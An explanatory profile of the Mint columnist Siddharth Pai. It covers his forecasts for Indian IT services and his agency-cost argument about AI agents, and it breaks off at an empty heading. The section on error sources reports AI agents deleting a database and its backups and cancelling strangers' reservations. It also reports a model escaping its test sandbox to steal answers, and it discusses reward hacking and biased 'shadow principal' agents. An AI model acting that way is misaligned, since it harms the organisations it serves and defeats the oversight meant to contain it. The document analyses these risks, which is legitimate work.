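# Siddharth Pai's Mint columns on AI risk, regulation and big-tech strategy

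## Who is Siddharth Pai, and what does he write about?

Siddharth Pai is a technology consultant, venture investor and newspaper columnist based in Bengaluru, the centre of India's software industry. He writes for Mint, an Indian business daily. In many of his 2025 columns, he asked how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect the Indian companies that write software for foreign clients, how AI systems that act on their own might go wrong, and whether the largest technology companies were spending their money sensibly. He spent much of his career working on technology contracts, through which companies hand work to other firms and try to make sure it is done, and he does not write as an AI researcher.

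### From outsourcing deals to venture capital

Pai has a commerce degree from Bangalore University, and an MBA in finance and a master's in applied economics from the University of Rochester in the United States, according to his publisher Penguin's biography of him, *Siddharth Pai*. His professors included the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, whose theory he later applied to AI. He held senior posts in the Americas, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region at IBM and at KPMG Consulting, which became BearingPoint. He moved to Asia in 2002. After that he was a partner at the advisory firm TPI, now ISG, and president of its Asia-Pacific business.

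ISG is less familiar than the other two names but probably matters more for the columns. ICAI's *Dinesh Goel* (2025), a profile of one of Pai's business partners on a site of India's chartered accountants' institute, describes ISG as a leading American technology advisory firm with a Nasdaq listing. Large companies that want to outsource hire such a firm to help them decide what work to hand over, compare bidders and negotiate terms. The supplier is very often an Indian IT services company, which writes, runs and maintains software for client companies. India exports these services on a large scale. So Pai knows the industry largely from the side of the buyer, who wants to know how many people the supplier will put on a job and what to pay for them.

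Sources differ on how much business Pai has handled. Penguin credits him with having "advised and completed" transactions worth over $20 billion, and the notes to a podcast, *EP 8 Sid Pai gives tips for tech entrepreneurs and more* (2021), repeat that figure. His own firm, Siana Capital, credits him with contract negotiations worth over $80 billion, in technology services, business processes, and mergers and acquisitions. The two figures may measure different things, since not every negotiation ends in a deal and several advisers can work on the same one. Neither comes with a list of transactions, and both come from organisations with something to sell. They show little beyond the fact that he worked on very large contracts.

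Pai founded the venture capital firm Siana Capital with Archana Hingorani, a former chief executive of the private-equity manager IL&FS Investment Managers. Siana buys stakes in young companies and earns a return if it can later sell those stakes for more. It looks for "deep science" and "deep technology" companies, whose products rest on a scientific or engineering advance and not just on a new way of selling something. It typically invests $1 million to $3 million, mostly in series A and series B funding rounds, which come after the initial "seed" stage, once a company has a product that customers want. The investor directory Altss' entry, *Siana Capital Management*, lists a staff of four and a founding date of 2018, while an entry of the same name in another directory, vcdir, gives 2017.

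Two other men with the same or nearly the same name appear in searches for him, but neither wrote the Mint columns. Siddarth Pai, spelled without the first "h", is a founding partner of 3one4 Capital. He is easy to confuse with the Mint columnist because both are Bangalore venture capitalists and Inc42's *Siddarth Pai* lists him as a columnist for that outlet. Cutter's *Siddharth Pai* describes a consultant in London who specialises in technology and media.

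### "Techproof Me"

In May 2022 Penguin Random House India published Pai's book *Techproof Me: The Art of Mastering Ever-changing Technology*. He wrote it for people in business who work with technology but have no training in it. He told the news agency PTI, for its report on the launch, that businesses are now "technology led rather than technology supported" and that only a small proportion of the people in them are technologists. He wanted to give the rest a "framework for thinking" that would outlast any particular gadget. The framework has four roles for the reader to play: soldier, originator, leader and empath (SOLE). The soldier, for example, learns how the organisation really works, and the originator connects problems in the world with ideas in technology.

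AI is one subject among many. In *Techprooved. But really?*, Shah (2022) recounts how Pai explains the difference between AI and automation. (The usual distinction is that ordinary automation follows rules written beforehand, while most modern AI learns its rules from examples.) Pai then argues that both will harm jobs and asks what anyone can do about it. He considers a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody whether they work or not, but rejects it. This appeared about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his worry about jobs predates the AI boom, though his 2025 columns make it much more specific.

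The reviews were critical. In *Jack of all technology, master of none*, The Hindu's reviewer complained that Pai "meanders" from idea to idea and leaves the reader without a clear picture of where things are going. The reviewer found the opening chapters' survey of current technology sketchy, and noted that Pai moves from there to F. W. Taylor, the American engineer who tried to make factory work scientific. Shah had much the same objection, and thought that a section could be moved from one chapter to another without anyone noticing. The book's 187 pages cover blockchain, gene editing, telemedicine, data privacy, working conditions at Uber and much else. A fair amount of the material also seemed to date from 2018, including a passage on a censored search engine for China that Google had abandoned in 2019. Shah did find the book easy to read and liked that it looked beyond computers and the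 internet.

These complaints are about breadth, and a newspaper column leaves less room for digression. In his columns, Pai usually discusses one development and makes one claim about it, so they are a better guide to his views than the book.

### The column

Pai was writing for the public well before his AI columns of 2025. The 2021 podcast introduced him as a "consultant, writer, and investor". In 2025 he seems to have had a fortnightly slot. Pieces under his name appeared on 4 March, 1 April, 10 June, 8 July, 22 July and 2 September, all Tuesdays, at intervals that are multiples of two weeks. A column on Wednesday 26 February doesn't fit this pattern. It came out six days before the 4 March column, which he began with "Last week, I wrote".

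Mint prints separate editions for different cities, and Pai's columns appear in those for Mumbai, New Delhi, Chennai and Kolkata. The readers are business people, and he fairly clearly writes for those who run, finance or work for companies that depend on software but who don't write any themselves. In *Here's How AI Assistants Threaten Indian Code Factories* (26 February 2025), for example, he explains that code must "compile" and that a missing comma can make a program end abnormally. He then explains how a program can run without error and still be useless, which he compares to a perfectly moulded iPhone cover made for a customer who owns a Samsung.

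That sort of homely comparison is typical. Pai also nearly always opens with something the reader already accepts or has seen in the news, then questions or reinterprets it within a paragraph or two. *AI frenzy* (2025), from 1 April, begins with Meta's plan to put more than $40 billion into AI infrastructure, grants that on the surface this "makes perfect sense", and then brings in the researchers who doubt it. *How AI May Beat Quantum Computing at Its Own Game* (2025), from 10 June, begins with decades of promises about quantum computers, which use quantum physics to attack problems beyond ordinary computers, then suggests that AI is delivering on those promises first. *OpenAI's India launch will steepen its learning curve* (2025), from September, begins with the news that ChatGPT is on offer for ₹399 a month. Pai sees this as more than a pricing decision, since India offers OpenAI a very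 large and very multilingual group of users to test its models on.

The headlines on Pai's columns are blunter than the text. Editors write the headlines and summary lines at most newspapers, and may well do so at Mint, so a phrase such as "Don't be naive" is weak evidence of how strongly Pai holds a view. Magzter, a digital newsstand that carries Mint's city editions, shows non-subscribers only the opening of many articles. This account of his arguments therefore relies on the columns that are publicly available, some only in part.

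### The terms he uses

Most of the 2025 columns are about generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images or other content on request. The user then decides what to do with the output.

An AI agent goes further by choosing and carrying out actions itself in pursuit of a goal, with limited human direction. A generative system asked about a late delivery may draft a letter to the supplier. An agent given the same instruction might look up the order, send the letter, cancel the contract if no answer comes, and place a new order elsewhere. The legal scholar Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes the field as moving from generative systems to agents. The economists Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, emphasize duration, describing agents that can plan and carry out complex tasks "over long time horizons" with little direct oversight. Pai, in his column of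 22 July, *Don't be naive* (2025), uses the industry's term, "agentic AI", for systems that weigh up inputs and start actions autonomously rather than merely following commands. In all three descriptions, a person no longer approves each step. None specifies how much independence a system needs to count as an agent, and software companies use the term loosely.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Newer models have long since surpassed the frontier models of early 2025, when Pai was writing about AI and Indian programmers.

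Pai uses the word "agent" in both its AI sense and its older economic sense. In economics, a principal delegates a task and an agent carries it out, as when shareholders rely on executives to run their company or a homeowner hires a builder. The agent has its own interests and usually knows more about the work than the principal does. Misalignment is the gap between what the agent pursues and what the principal wants. Pai attributes it to perverse incentives, bad information or opportunism, and his corporate examples are executives who make acquisitions out of vanity, entrench themselves or raise their own pay. AI researchers also call a system misaligned when its behaviour departs from what its developers or users intended.

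Agency costs are what the principal loses through this gap plus what it spends on narrowing it. Suppose an unsupervised manager would waste ₹10 lakh of the owner's money in a year (a lakh is 100,000). The owner hires an auditor for ₹3 lakh, and the waste falls to ₹2 lakh. The agency cost is now ₹5 lakh, the auditor's fee plus the remaining waste. The auditor was worth hiring, but a second at the same fee would make things worse, since at most ₹2 lakh of waste is left to save. Kolt also applies this branch of economics to AI agents, so Pai is not alone in making the comparison. How well it fits a machine depends on the argument he builds on it.

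### What he stands to gain or lose

Pai has money and a reputation in the markets he writes about. It helps to know which conclusions would serve those interests, though having them doesn't make him wrong.

As an adviser, Pai has a business interest in big, confusing change. Companies pay consultants when they believe something large is happening that they can't handle alone. A column telling executives that AI will upend their suppliers, or that their new AI agents need watching, is good for that business whether or not it is true. So is his column of 8 July 2025, *India's IT firms have an opportunity in AI's trust deficit*, in which he sees an opening for people who supervise AI's work and quotes a colleague in support.

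Pai's interests as an investor are harder to determine. Siana's own site includes enterprise technology and subscription software in its list of sectors, but not AI, while Altss also lists AI and machine learning. Siana does name AI among the fields in which Pai himself mentors start-ups and invests as an "angel", putting his own money into very young companies. So he very likely gains if Indian AI start-ups do well, though outsiders cannot work out how much. Vcdir's list of Siana's portfolio companies includes Gramophone, ekincare, Zumutor Biologics and Metadome.ai, but no large IT exporter or developer of frontier models. Pai is therefore not promoting one of those holdings when he criticises Meta's spending or doubts Salesforce's promises. He may have an indirect interest, because start-ups that rent AI models from the big companies do better when the models are cheap.

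In *AI is changing the role of venture capital for startups* (4 March 2025), Pai writes that new software companies can use generative AI to build their products and so need less money from investors like him. This argument goes against his own interest to some extent, but a fund that invests $1 million to $3 million at a time might do rather well if that sum can build a whole product. The investors with most to fear would be those with far larger funds to invest.

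## What does he expect AI to do to Indian software firms and start-ups?

Pai expects AI to take over much of the programming that Indian IT services firms sell. He thinks they can recover some of the lost revenue by supervising AI and connecting it to their clients' systems. His view of the threat has stayed fairly steady since February 2025, but he has changed his mind a good deal about the opportunity.

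### Paying for people

For about three decades the Indian firms sold foreign companies the work of lower-paid engineers. Kashish, who writes for a newsletter of the Indian stockbroker Zerodha, describes the business as taking work that costs $150 an hour in New York, giving it to engineers in Bengaluru who cost a fraction of that, and keeping the difference. Firms grew by adding engineers. Bardia (2025), in *GenAI Recodes Indian IT Shift*, reported that companies such as Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) typically bill clients partly by the number of people on a project. Outlook Business' *From Wall Street to Dalal Street, the Billable-Hour Era Is Being Questioned* puts the industry's exports at roughly $224 billion a year and its direct workforce at nearly six million.

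When AI writes code, the number of people no longer has to grow in step with the amount of work. Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs 100 engineers for a year of 2,000 hours each. The client pays $30 an hour, and each hour costs the firm $20 in pay and overheads. With AI, 60 engineers can do the same job.

| Illustrative case | Engineers | Client pays | Staff cost | Left for the firm |
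|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, billed by the hour | 100 | $6.0m | $4.0m | $2.0m |
| With AI, billed by the hour | 60 | $3.6m | $2.4m | $1.2m |
| With AI, old price kept | 60 | $6.0m | $2.4m | $3.6m |
| With AI, price cut by a fifth | 60 | $4.8m | $2.4m | $2.4m |

A firm that bills by the hour delivers the same software and loses 40% of its revenue. If it could charge the old price for the finished job, its profit would nearly double, but clients know the work has become cheaper and rivals will offer to do it for less. If it cuts the price by a fifth, its revenue falls but its profit still rises a little. The example leaves out the cost of the AI tools, and of the 40 engineers until the firm reassigns or dismisses them. The damage therefore depends heavily on how much of the saving the firm keeps, which is a matter of bargaining as much as technology. That is why, as Bardia reported, firms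 were moving towards prices based on results.

Others had raised this worry before Pai. *GenAI shadow over IT Inc.'s app, client support businesses* (Bardia and Sood, 2024) reported in Mint the previous December that analysts and executives expected pressure on prices from 2025, as contracts heavy on coding and phone support came up for renewal.

### A few experts and some small teams

In his column of 26 February 2025, Pai also described which programmers would remain. AI assistants had trained on billions of snippets of existing code and become good at writing code that runs. Getting a whole set of programs to carry out a business function, such as paying suppliers, was harder even when people wrote everything by hand, so a firm still needs people who understand the client's business.

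On 4 March, Pai described AI's effect on software jobs as a "polarization". He expects a few elite engineers, who understand both large-system design and the business they serve, to earn very high pay for fixing AI-written code. Small teams of low-level engineers will generate that code with AI assistants, replacing the vast teams that large projects used to need.

This forecast depends on AI staying much worse at serving a business function than at writing code that runs. But by August 2025 Pai was describing AI agents that increasingly handled testing, which is how programmers find out whether software does its job. AI was already moving into the experts' half of the work. A firm that hires few juniors now may also have few experts in ten years, because engineers learn how a client's business works largely by spending years on its less interesting software.

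### Start-ups that need less money

Pai expected start-ups to show the change first. In the March column, he wrote that before generative AI, software founders sought large rounds of venture capital to pay "small armies" of programmers. With AI writing the basic code, they need fewer programmers and less venture capital. That month Garry Tan, who runs the American start-up investor Y Combinator, gave a similar view with an estimate based on impression rather than measurement. According to Fortune (2025), he thought ten people coding with AI could do work that might otherwise have taken 50 or 100 engineers.

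Pai later extended the argument to founders who can't program. *Vibe coding* (Pai, 2025), published on 25 November, describes a way of building software by feel, in which someone combines ready-made modules, asks an AI assistant for the missing pieces and adjusts the result until it works. He called this "heresy" to classically trained engineers but close to how people really build many systems, especially early on. *The advent of vibe coding* (Pai, 2026), published in January in the Financial Express, another Indian business daily, describes users telling the AI in plain English what program they want. A founder who can do that may have something to show customers before hiring anyone.

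But programmers' pay is only part of what a start-up spends. A start-up that planned to spend $2 million of a $3 million round on programmers, and now needs a quarter as many, can manage with $1.5 million if its other costs stay the same. Those costs may well rise, because its rivals and customers can build a similar product just as cheaply. In remarks that Kashish collected, Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, told investors that building applications had become so simple that companies would often build what they used to buy. A start-up might then spend its savings on finding and keeping customers.

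Pai's claim is plausible but unproven without a comparison of similar software companies before and after 2023, covering their early funding rounds and the number of programmers each one hired. Total venture funding would be a poor test because a few AI developers raising enormous sums can push the total up while ordinary software companies raise less, and a change in interest rates can affect funding for all of them at once.

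### Selling trust

On 8 July 2025 Pai suggested that the big Indian firms could charge for human oversight of AI, and for making its work transparent and explainable enough for a client to audit. He still thought AI was "set to decimate their computer programming work", but he argued that the more code AI wrote, the more clients would worry about whether they could rely on it.

Pai took the idea of an "AI trust crisis" from Siddharth Shah, whom he introduced as "my colleague". Shah may work with him at Siana Capital, but this is unconfirmed. Either way, a colleague's opinion is not independent evidence that clients will pay.

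Pai's examples were TCS and the smaller LTIMindtree. TCS was retraining its developers to use AI tools, letting AI write routine code and keeping people in charge of the critical parts. LTIMindtree presented AI as a way to make programmers more productive rather than to replace them, and Pai thought it could add oversight and get trial projects to nervous clients faster. He expected many corporate AI projects to stall without such oversight. He may be right about that, but the examples don't establish a new source of revenue, because a client who pays for working software already expects somebody to have checked it.

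### How the forecast changed

Pai's traceable columns on AI and Indian IT begin in February 2025, so there are no forecasts from 2023 or 2024 to compare with his later ones. Since then, his tone has varied between more and less optimistic.

Pai's (2025) gloomiest column, *The Great AI Shake-Up*, came six weeks after the one on trust. TCS had announced that it would lay off 12,000 people, about 2% of its staff and mostly middle and senior managers. Pai saw this as a sign that the industry's "pyramid", with its broad base of inexpensive engineers, was starting to fail. He cited forecasts, which he did not name, that up to half a million jobs could go within a few years, or about 9% of the 5.6 million people he said the industry employed.

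By the end of the year, he was optimistic about Indian IT firms. In *The 2026 AI opportunity for India’s IT services sector* (Pai, 2025), he expected companies to spend 2026 building existing AI models into their everyday work. Someone would have to link those models to company databases, teach them the business rules, secure them and check their results, and Indian firms had done that kind of work for years. A week later, in *Indian IT and AI’s dawn* (Pai, 2025), published in the Financial Express, he called AI a "very sharp, somewhat wobbly tool" and thought firms that had spent decades connecting old mainframes to newer software were well suited to handling it.

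At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work. The plug-ins automated tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. Shares in Indian IT exporters fell 6% on 4 February, according to Reuters' *Indian tech stocks slump as Anthropic’s AI tool raises global staffing concerns* (2026). In *Who will manage AI tool data?*, Pai (2026) thought the investors were reacting to a real danger. He argued that an agent that remembers earlier instructions and learns how an organisation works threatens both software products and "the services layered on top of them".

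Integration is one of those services, so this is hard to reconcile with what he had written six weeks earlier. Both views could be right if integration pays well for a few years and agents then learn to do it, but Pai didn't date either prediction. It seems more likely that he was responding to each month's news, and that layoffs and a market fall prompted the more pessimistic columns. His proposed remedy also changed, from checking AI's code in July to installing AI in December.

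### What happened at the firms

Employment figures give Pai his clearest support. TCS had 19,755 fewer employees at the end of September 2025 than three months before, a drop of 3.2% that took its workforce below 600,000, according to Bloomberg's *AI Push Drives Record Job Cuts at Top India Private Employer TCS* (2025). That figure includes people who chose to leave. HCLTech's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, said that revenue had grown 4% to 5% over a couple of years while headcount had not grown. Coforge, a mid-sized firm, increased revenue by roughly 30% in the financial year to March 2026 but spending on employees by only about 20%, according to Kashish. Infosys, by contrast, added about 13,000 people in the first three quarters of that year.

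AI's role in the layoffs is less clear. TCS's chief executive attributed them to mismatched skills. Zerodha, in a separate newsletter, doubted that AI played a large part, because many of those who lost their jobs seem to have been project managers with 10 to 20 years' experience, and AI is a more direct threat to entry-level work. That objection is reasonable, though smaller teams also need fewer managers. Vijayakumar's comments support Pai more directly. He said HCLTech couldn't easily redeploy some of the people it had released because automation was now meeting some of the demand for entry-level skills. This also suggests that the low-level engineers in Pai's small teams are less safe than he supposed.

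Revenue has held up better than the word "decimate" suggests. The industry body Nasscom expected IT services to grow 6% to $315 billion in 2026, according to The Core, although KPMG (2026) noted slowing growth at the largest firms.

The executives disagree about prices. Ashok Soota, the chairman of Happiest Minds, told The Week (2026) that his company had seen no pricing pressure. But Vijayakumar estimated that a contract once worth $100 million would now bring in perhaps $80 million, so HCLTech had to put in 25% to 30% more effort to reach the same total. Jayesh Sanghrajka, the finance chief of Infosys, said on one call that new AI work fetched better prices, while on the whole clients got the benefit of higher productivity. Kashish points out that both can be true, because clients can measure the savings on old work but don't yet know what the new work is worth.

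Optimists hope that cheaper software will lead companies to order much more of it. The asset manager DSP (2026) compares this to the Jevons paradox, an economist's observation in 1865 that England burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. A project that made no sense at $5 million might go ahead at $2 million, but a firm would need two and a half projects at the lower price to match the revenue from one at the higher price. Infosys has so far seen something like the opposite. Sanghrajka said that most of its growth that year came from higher prices, while volumes were "softer". A weak economy could also explain the softer volumes, and this is only one year at one company.

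### Could checking replace the lost work?

Pai was right that checking would become a problem. By August 2026, Hindustan Times' *We taught machines to generate answers* (2026) called verification the bottleneck in AI and warned that India was adopting AI faster than it could check it. There is some paid work in checking. Wipro told investors that a large technology company had hired it to run the company's frontier AI models, including governance and evaluation. This is close to what Pai had in mind, although the customer is a company with its own models rather than one of the anxious corporate clients in his July column.

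Elsewhere, trust looks more like a requirement for winning business. Nitin Rakesh, the chief executive of Mphasis, said that clients now ask for live demonstrations before they choose a supplier. Pai expected the opportunity to be in putting AI to use inside companies, but HCLTech's new revenue comes largely from other work. Vijayakumar said in the quarter to December 2025 that the real acceleration was in foundational work such as designing custom chips, and not necessarily in putting AI to use inside companies.

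Vijayakumar estimated that AI could disrupt 40% of the industry, and that this part might shrink by 3% to 5% a year for a few years. Based on Nasscom's figure of $315 billion, that would be a loss of roughly $4 billion to $6 billion in the first year, with further losses after that. Checking is less likely to make up for this if, as Pai expects, only a few elite engineers do it. In the illustrative project above, the firm lost $2.4 million because it billed by the hour. To recover that, five experts working 2,000 hours each would have to charge $240 an hour, which is eight times the old rate and well above the $150 that Kashish gives for New York. Checking could earn those five people good money and still leave the firm much smaller.

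Machines will also do some of the checking. Running tests and looking for common errors are tasks with fairly clear right answers, and by August 2025 Pai was describing AI agents as doing more of the testing. Supervision adds to the cost of using AI, so clients will want it to be cheaper as soon as possible. People will probably still judge whether a program does what the client really needed, and take responsibility when it doesn't. An Indian firm could charge for accepting that responsibility, as an insurer charges a premium, but it would then have to pay when the AI got something wrong.

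## What does he think can go wrong with AI?

Pai worries that AI agents with permission to spend a company's money or change its records may use that permission in ways the company didn't want. He thinks companies that hand work to agents will still have to pay to control them. He made this argument on 22 July 2025, two weeks after suggesting that Indian firms could sell human oversight of AI, and the later column gives an economic reason why companies would buy it.

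### From executives to software

Pai starts from Jensen and Meckling's theory of agency costs. Shareholders bear these costs when they rely on executives, and they use boards and elaborate pay schemes to limit the costs.

Pai observes that companies increasingly delegate work to software instead of people. He names Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, as one of the idea's keenest supporters. In Pai's account, Benioff imagines AI agents as "quasi-employees" that deal with customers, start purchases, adjust workflows and operate other software.

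The column's conclusion is in its headline, "Agentic AI won't eliminate agency costs". An editor may have written the headline, but it fits the opening paragraphs. It is fairly natural to hope otherwise, because software has no vanity or career ambitions. If agency costs came only from human selfishness, replacing people with software would remove them.

Jensen and Meckling's 1976 paper, *Theory of the Firm*, does begin with self-interest. Its central case is an owner who runs a company and sells some of the shares. While she owns all of them, a ₹1 lakh carpet for her office costs her ₹1 lakh. Once she has sold 40%, the same carpet costs her ₹60,000 and the other shareholders pay the rest, so she will buy some things she would otherwise have gone without. Investors expect this and pay less for the shares. The owner therefore bears the cost herself, which gives her a good reason to accept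 limits on her spending.

The paper divides agency costs into three parts:

$$\text{agency costs} = \text{monitoring costs} + \text{bonding costs} + \text{residual loss}$$

Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to watch and restrain the agent, through audits, budget limits and pay schemes. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to reassure the principal, for instance by paying for an outside audit or guaranteeing compensation for misconduct. Residual loss is what the principal still loses after both sides have spent as much as is worthwhile.

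Pai's claim is almost impossible to dispute on this definition, because an AI agent that departs from its principal's wishes even occasionally creates some agency cost. A company deciding whether to use one needs to know how large that cost is compared with the cost of having a person do the same job.

### A purchasing agent, with numbers

Suppose a manufacturer lets an AI agent approve its routine purchases, which total 20,000 orders a year worth ₹20 crore (₹200 million). The agent wrongly approves 2% of the orders, including duplicate invoices and parts nobody needs, and each mistake wastes ₹10,000 on average. Having a person check an order costs ₹100, and she catches 80% of the waste in the orders she checks. The largest 10% of orders account for half of the waste, and the largest 30% account for 80% of it.

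| Orders a person checks | Cost of checking | Waste that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ₹0 | ₹40 lakh | ₹40 lakh |
| Largest 10% | ₹2 lakh | ₹24 lakh | ₹26 lakh |
| Largest 30% | ₹6 lakh | ₹14.4 lakh | ₹20.4 lakh |
| All | ₹20 lakh | ₹8 lakh | ₹28 lakh |

Of these four policies, checking the largest 30% of orders is best for the company. Checking the rest would prevent another ₹6.4 lakh of waste but cost another ₹14 lakh. The software vendor could also pay ₹3 lakh a year for outside tests, which would be a form of bonding. If the tests cut bad approvals by a quarter, the remaining waste falls to ₹10.8 lakh and the total cost to ₹19.8 lakh, so the tests are just about worth having.

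By comparison, five clerks cost the company ₹45 lakh a year, with ₹30 lakh in wages and ₹15 lakh in agency costs from padded invoices and a manager's time. If the AI agent's fee is ₹5 lakh, its total cost is about ₹25 lakh. The company saves about ₹20 lakh a year even though its agency costs have risen. Pai could therefore be right that agency costs survive, and Salesforce's product could still be worth buying.

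The averages leave out rare disasters, though. A 4% chance each year that the agent does something that costs the company ₹5 crore would wipe out the saving. The clerks could cause a disaster too, but probably a smaller one, because each handles only a fifth of the orders, while a flaw in the agent can affect every order on the same afternoon. A buyer also has very little evidence to tell a 4% chance from a 1% chance.

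Delegation is supposed to save attention as well as money. Knowledge Problem, an economics blog, makes this point about AI agents and adds that the people who delegate still bear the financial, legal and reputational consequences when agents "act badly or oddly". Checking 6,000 orders a year uses some of the attention the manufacturer hoped to save. If the person checking gets bored and approves most of them without looking closely, the company pays for monitoring and still gets the waste.

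### Where the errors come from

Many failures of AI agents look rather different from that of an executive who buys a rival company out of vanity. The executive usually knows what the shareholders want and prefers something else. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, the computer scientists Raghavan and Schneier (2026) describe three AI failures from that year. In one, an agent on a routine task at a company hit a snag and, while trying to solve it, deleted the company's database and all its backups. In another, an agent got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. In the third, an unreleased OpenAI model taking a hacking test left the isolated environment its developers had put it in and broke into another company to steal the answers.

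Raghavan and Schneier compare such systems to genies, because in each case the AI completed the task it was given. The gym user presumably wanted a place in the class, but not at a stranger's expense, and had never thought to say so. The model that stole test answers had no salary or promotion riding on the result, though the theft does look like opportunism. These three striking incidents show that an agent can cause serious harm without wanting anything for itself in the way an executive does, but a company can't use them to estimate how often to expect one.

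Some of these errors start with the instructions. If the manufacturer tells its agent never to let the factory run out of bolts, the agent may buy ten years' supply. In Kolt's harder case, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user doesn't say which methods are off limits, how often to ask for consent, or whether the agent may pass some of the work to other agents. A human trader would get many of the answers from law, custom and a fairly good idea of what would annoy the client. An AI agent may know the same customs from its training, but it may not apply them when they get in the way of the target.

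Other errors start in training. Developers train agents partly by giving them a numerical reward for finishing tasks. This works a little like a sales bonus, which encourages people to sell even to customers who can't pay, unless the scheme also counts bad debts. Similarly, an agent rewarded for finishing tasks may have learned to get round obstacles, including those somebody put there for a reason. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't cover everything that might happen, and a reward scheme for an AI system is always incomplete in this sense.

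Who can fix an error depends on its source. The manufacturer can rewrite a bad instruction the same day. If the model is at fault, the manufacturer generally can't retrain it, so it has to wait for the developer or restrict what the agent can access. Some errors don't involve a difference in aims. An agent might misread a smudged invoice, as a clerk might, and better incentives wouldn't help either of them read it.

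### What takes the place of pay?

The comparison between rewards and pay fails once the agent starts work. An employee keeps wanting her bonus, and her employer can change its terms next year. The developer chose the agent's rewards, and the agent received them earlier, during training. If the manufacturer promises a bonus in the agent's instructions, that might change what the agent does, but only in the way any other sentence there might.

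Kolt doubts more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the conventional remedies for agency problems, will work on AI agents, because these agents make decisions that people can't interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale. His doubt about enforcement is hard to dispute. A company can sack a clerk or take him to court, and fear of this keeps some clerks honest. It can also switch off an AI agent, but the threat won't deter the agent unless it has somehow developed a goal of staying on, which would be a worse problem.

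AI agents are harder to monitor than people in some ways and easier in others. Speed makes it harder, because a person can keep up with an agent that approves 20,000 orders in a year but not with one that approves them in an hour. But the manufacturer can test an agent on thousands of fake orders before trusting it with any money, and can then record every step it takes, which no clerk would accept. The tests are useful only if the agent behaves the same way at work, and the limits on its access also have to hold, which they didn't with the OpenAI model. For a limited job such as approving invoices, software may well be easier to supervise than people. That advantage probably shrinks as the job gets broader, because nobody can simulate every situation that a "quasi-employee" will meet.

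In *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, published on Substack, sphelps argues that better training can never completely remove misalignment, because one model serves many users whose values differ. For example, one manufacturer wants the cheapest bolts, while another wants the supplier that has never missed a delivery. That difference is easy to handle because each company can tell the agent what it prefers. The argument is stronger for the many choices that users never think to mention, where the agent falls back on defaults from its training.

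### Whose agent is it?

In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) question whether an agent works only for its user, as the example has so far assumed of the manufacturer's agent. Most users don't build the agents that act for them, so an agent may also serve its developer, the platform it runs on, or an advertiser. Stocker and Lehr call these parties "shadow principals". The user may be unable to detect their influence and may believe he has exclusive control.

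In the purchasing example, suppose the agent's seller takes a commission from one supplier, and the agent sends that supplier half of the manufacturer's business at prices 2% above the market. On ₹10 crore of orders, this costs the manufacturer ₹20 lakh a year, about as much as all the other agency costs together. A person checking orders one at a time would approve them all, because each is for something the factory needs at a price that looks normal. They would find the pattern only by comparing prices across suppliers.

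Here the theory that Pai uses fits very well, better than it fits the agent alone. The seller is a business with interests of its own. It responds to money, signs contracts and can lose a lawsuit. The manufacturer could forbid commissions in the contract, demand the right to audit, or pay more for an agent whose maker has no advertising business. Pay and contracts don't do much to discipline the software, but they can discipline the people who make it. (Whether the law should impose duties on those companies is a separate question.)

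Stocker and Lehr think that openness about whose interests an agent serves would solve only part of the problem. Users with money and technical skill can customise an agent or build one, while less sophisticated users take what the platform offers and are more exposed to flattery and nudging. Suppliers will have agents too, and when a buying agent bargains with a selling agent, the better one may get the better price. Companies may then spend heavily just to keep up with each other. Stocker and Lehr also point out that the better an agent serves its user, the more the user trusts it and the more harm it can do if it goes wrong. After a good year, the manufacturer in the example would be tempted to check only the largest 10% of orders.

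Stocker and Lehr's essay is about what could happen, and it doesn't measure how often agents favour somebody else. They acknowledge that the problem is familiar from search engines and social media. That comparison suggests the risk is real, but also that people will keep using a product with divided loyalties if it is useful enough. Stocker and Lehr want better ways to measure how agents behave and what bargains they strike, because a company has to detect a bias before it can write a contract against it.

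### Agents that check each other

A company might try to cut the cost of supervision by having one AI agent check another. The manufacturer's human checker costs ₹100 an order, and a second agent might cost ₹2. If the second agent caught waste as well as she does, the company could check all 20,000 orders for ₹40,000 and cut its total agency costs to ₹8.4 lakh.

But groups of agents may have their own problems. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) describes managers who add AI agents to human teams and find that the agents don't follow instructions faithfully, or waste time on jobs that older, simpler systems could have done. It also reports that groups of agents interact more like humans as they take on tasks that require cooperation.

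The ₹2 checker would be a poor bargain if those dynamics include the human habit of leaving a problem to somebody else. Suppose the first agent lets through twice as many bad orders because another agent will look at them, and the second catches only half. The waste then returns to ₹40 lakh, the same as with no checking. Two agents built on the same model may also miss the same errors. The manufacturer can test for both problems by adding known bad orders and counting how many get past both agents. But someone has to prepare those orders and read the results, which brings back some of the cost of supervision.

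### Extinction and frontier AI

It is not established whether Pai thinks AI could cause human extinction, whether he thinks developers should pause, or how safe he considers frontier AI. He had written about generative AI for Mint by May 2023, when the communications agency MSL (2023) named him among the experts whose articles Mint was promoting on Twitter. None of his publicly available columns discusses extinction warnings or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In his column on agency costs, he worries about how companies will supervise AI agents, but that concern is compatible with almost any view about extinction.

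## What does he say about the big AI companies and how to regulate them?

Pai has written more about the big AI companies' spending than about the possible dangers of their models. In April 2025 he asked whether they were building too many data centres. In June he discussed Meta's attempt to overtake its rivals, and in September he explained what OpenAI could gain from selling ChatGPT cheaply in India. He has no known column on AI regulation in India, the European Union, the United States or China, so his position on regulation is unclear.

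His view of how OpenAI is governed is also missing, though its board crisis of November 2023 seems well suited to a student of Jensen and Meckling. According to Mint's *The OpenAI saga puts tech governance in the spotlight* (2023), the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft hired him, and he then returned to run OpenAI, all within five days. About 700 employees had threatened to walk out. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI but had little control over its board.

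### Too many data centres?

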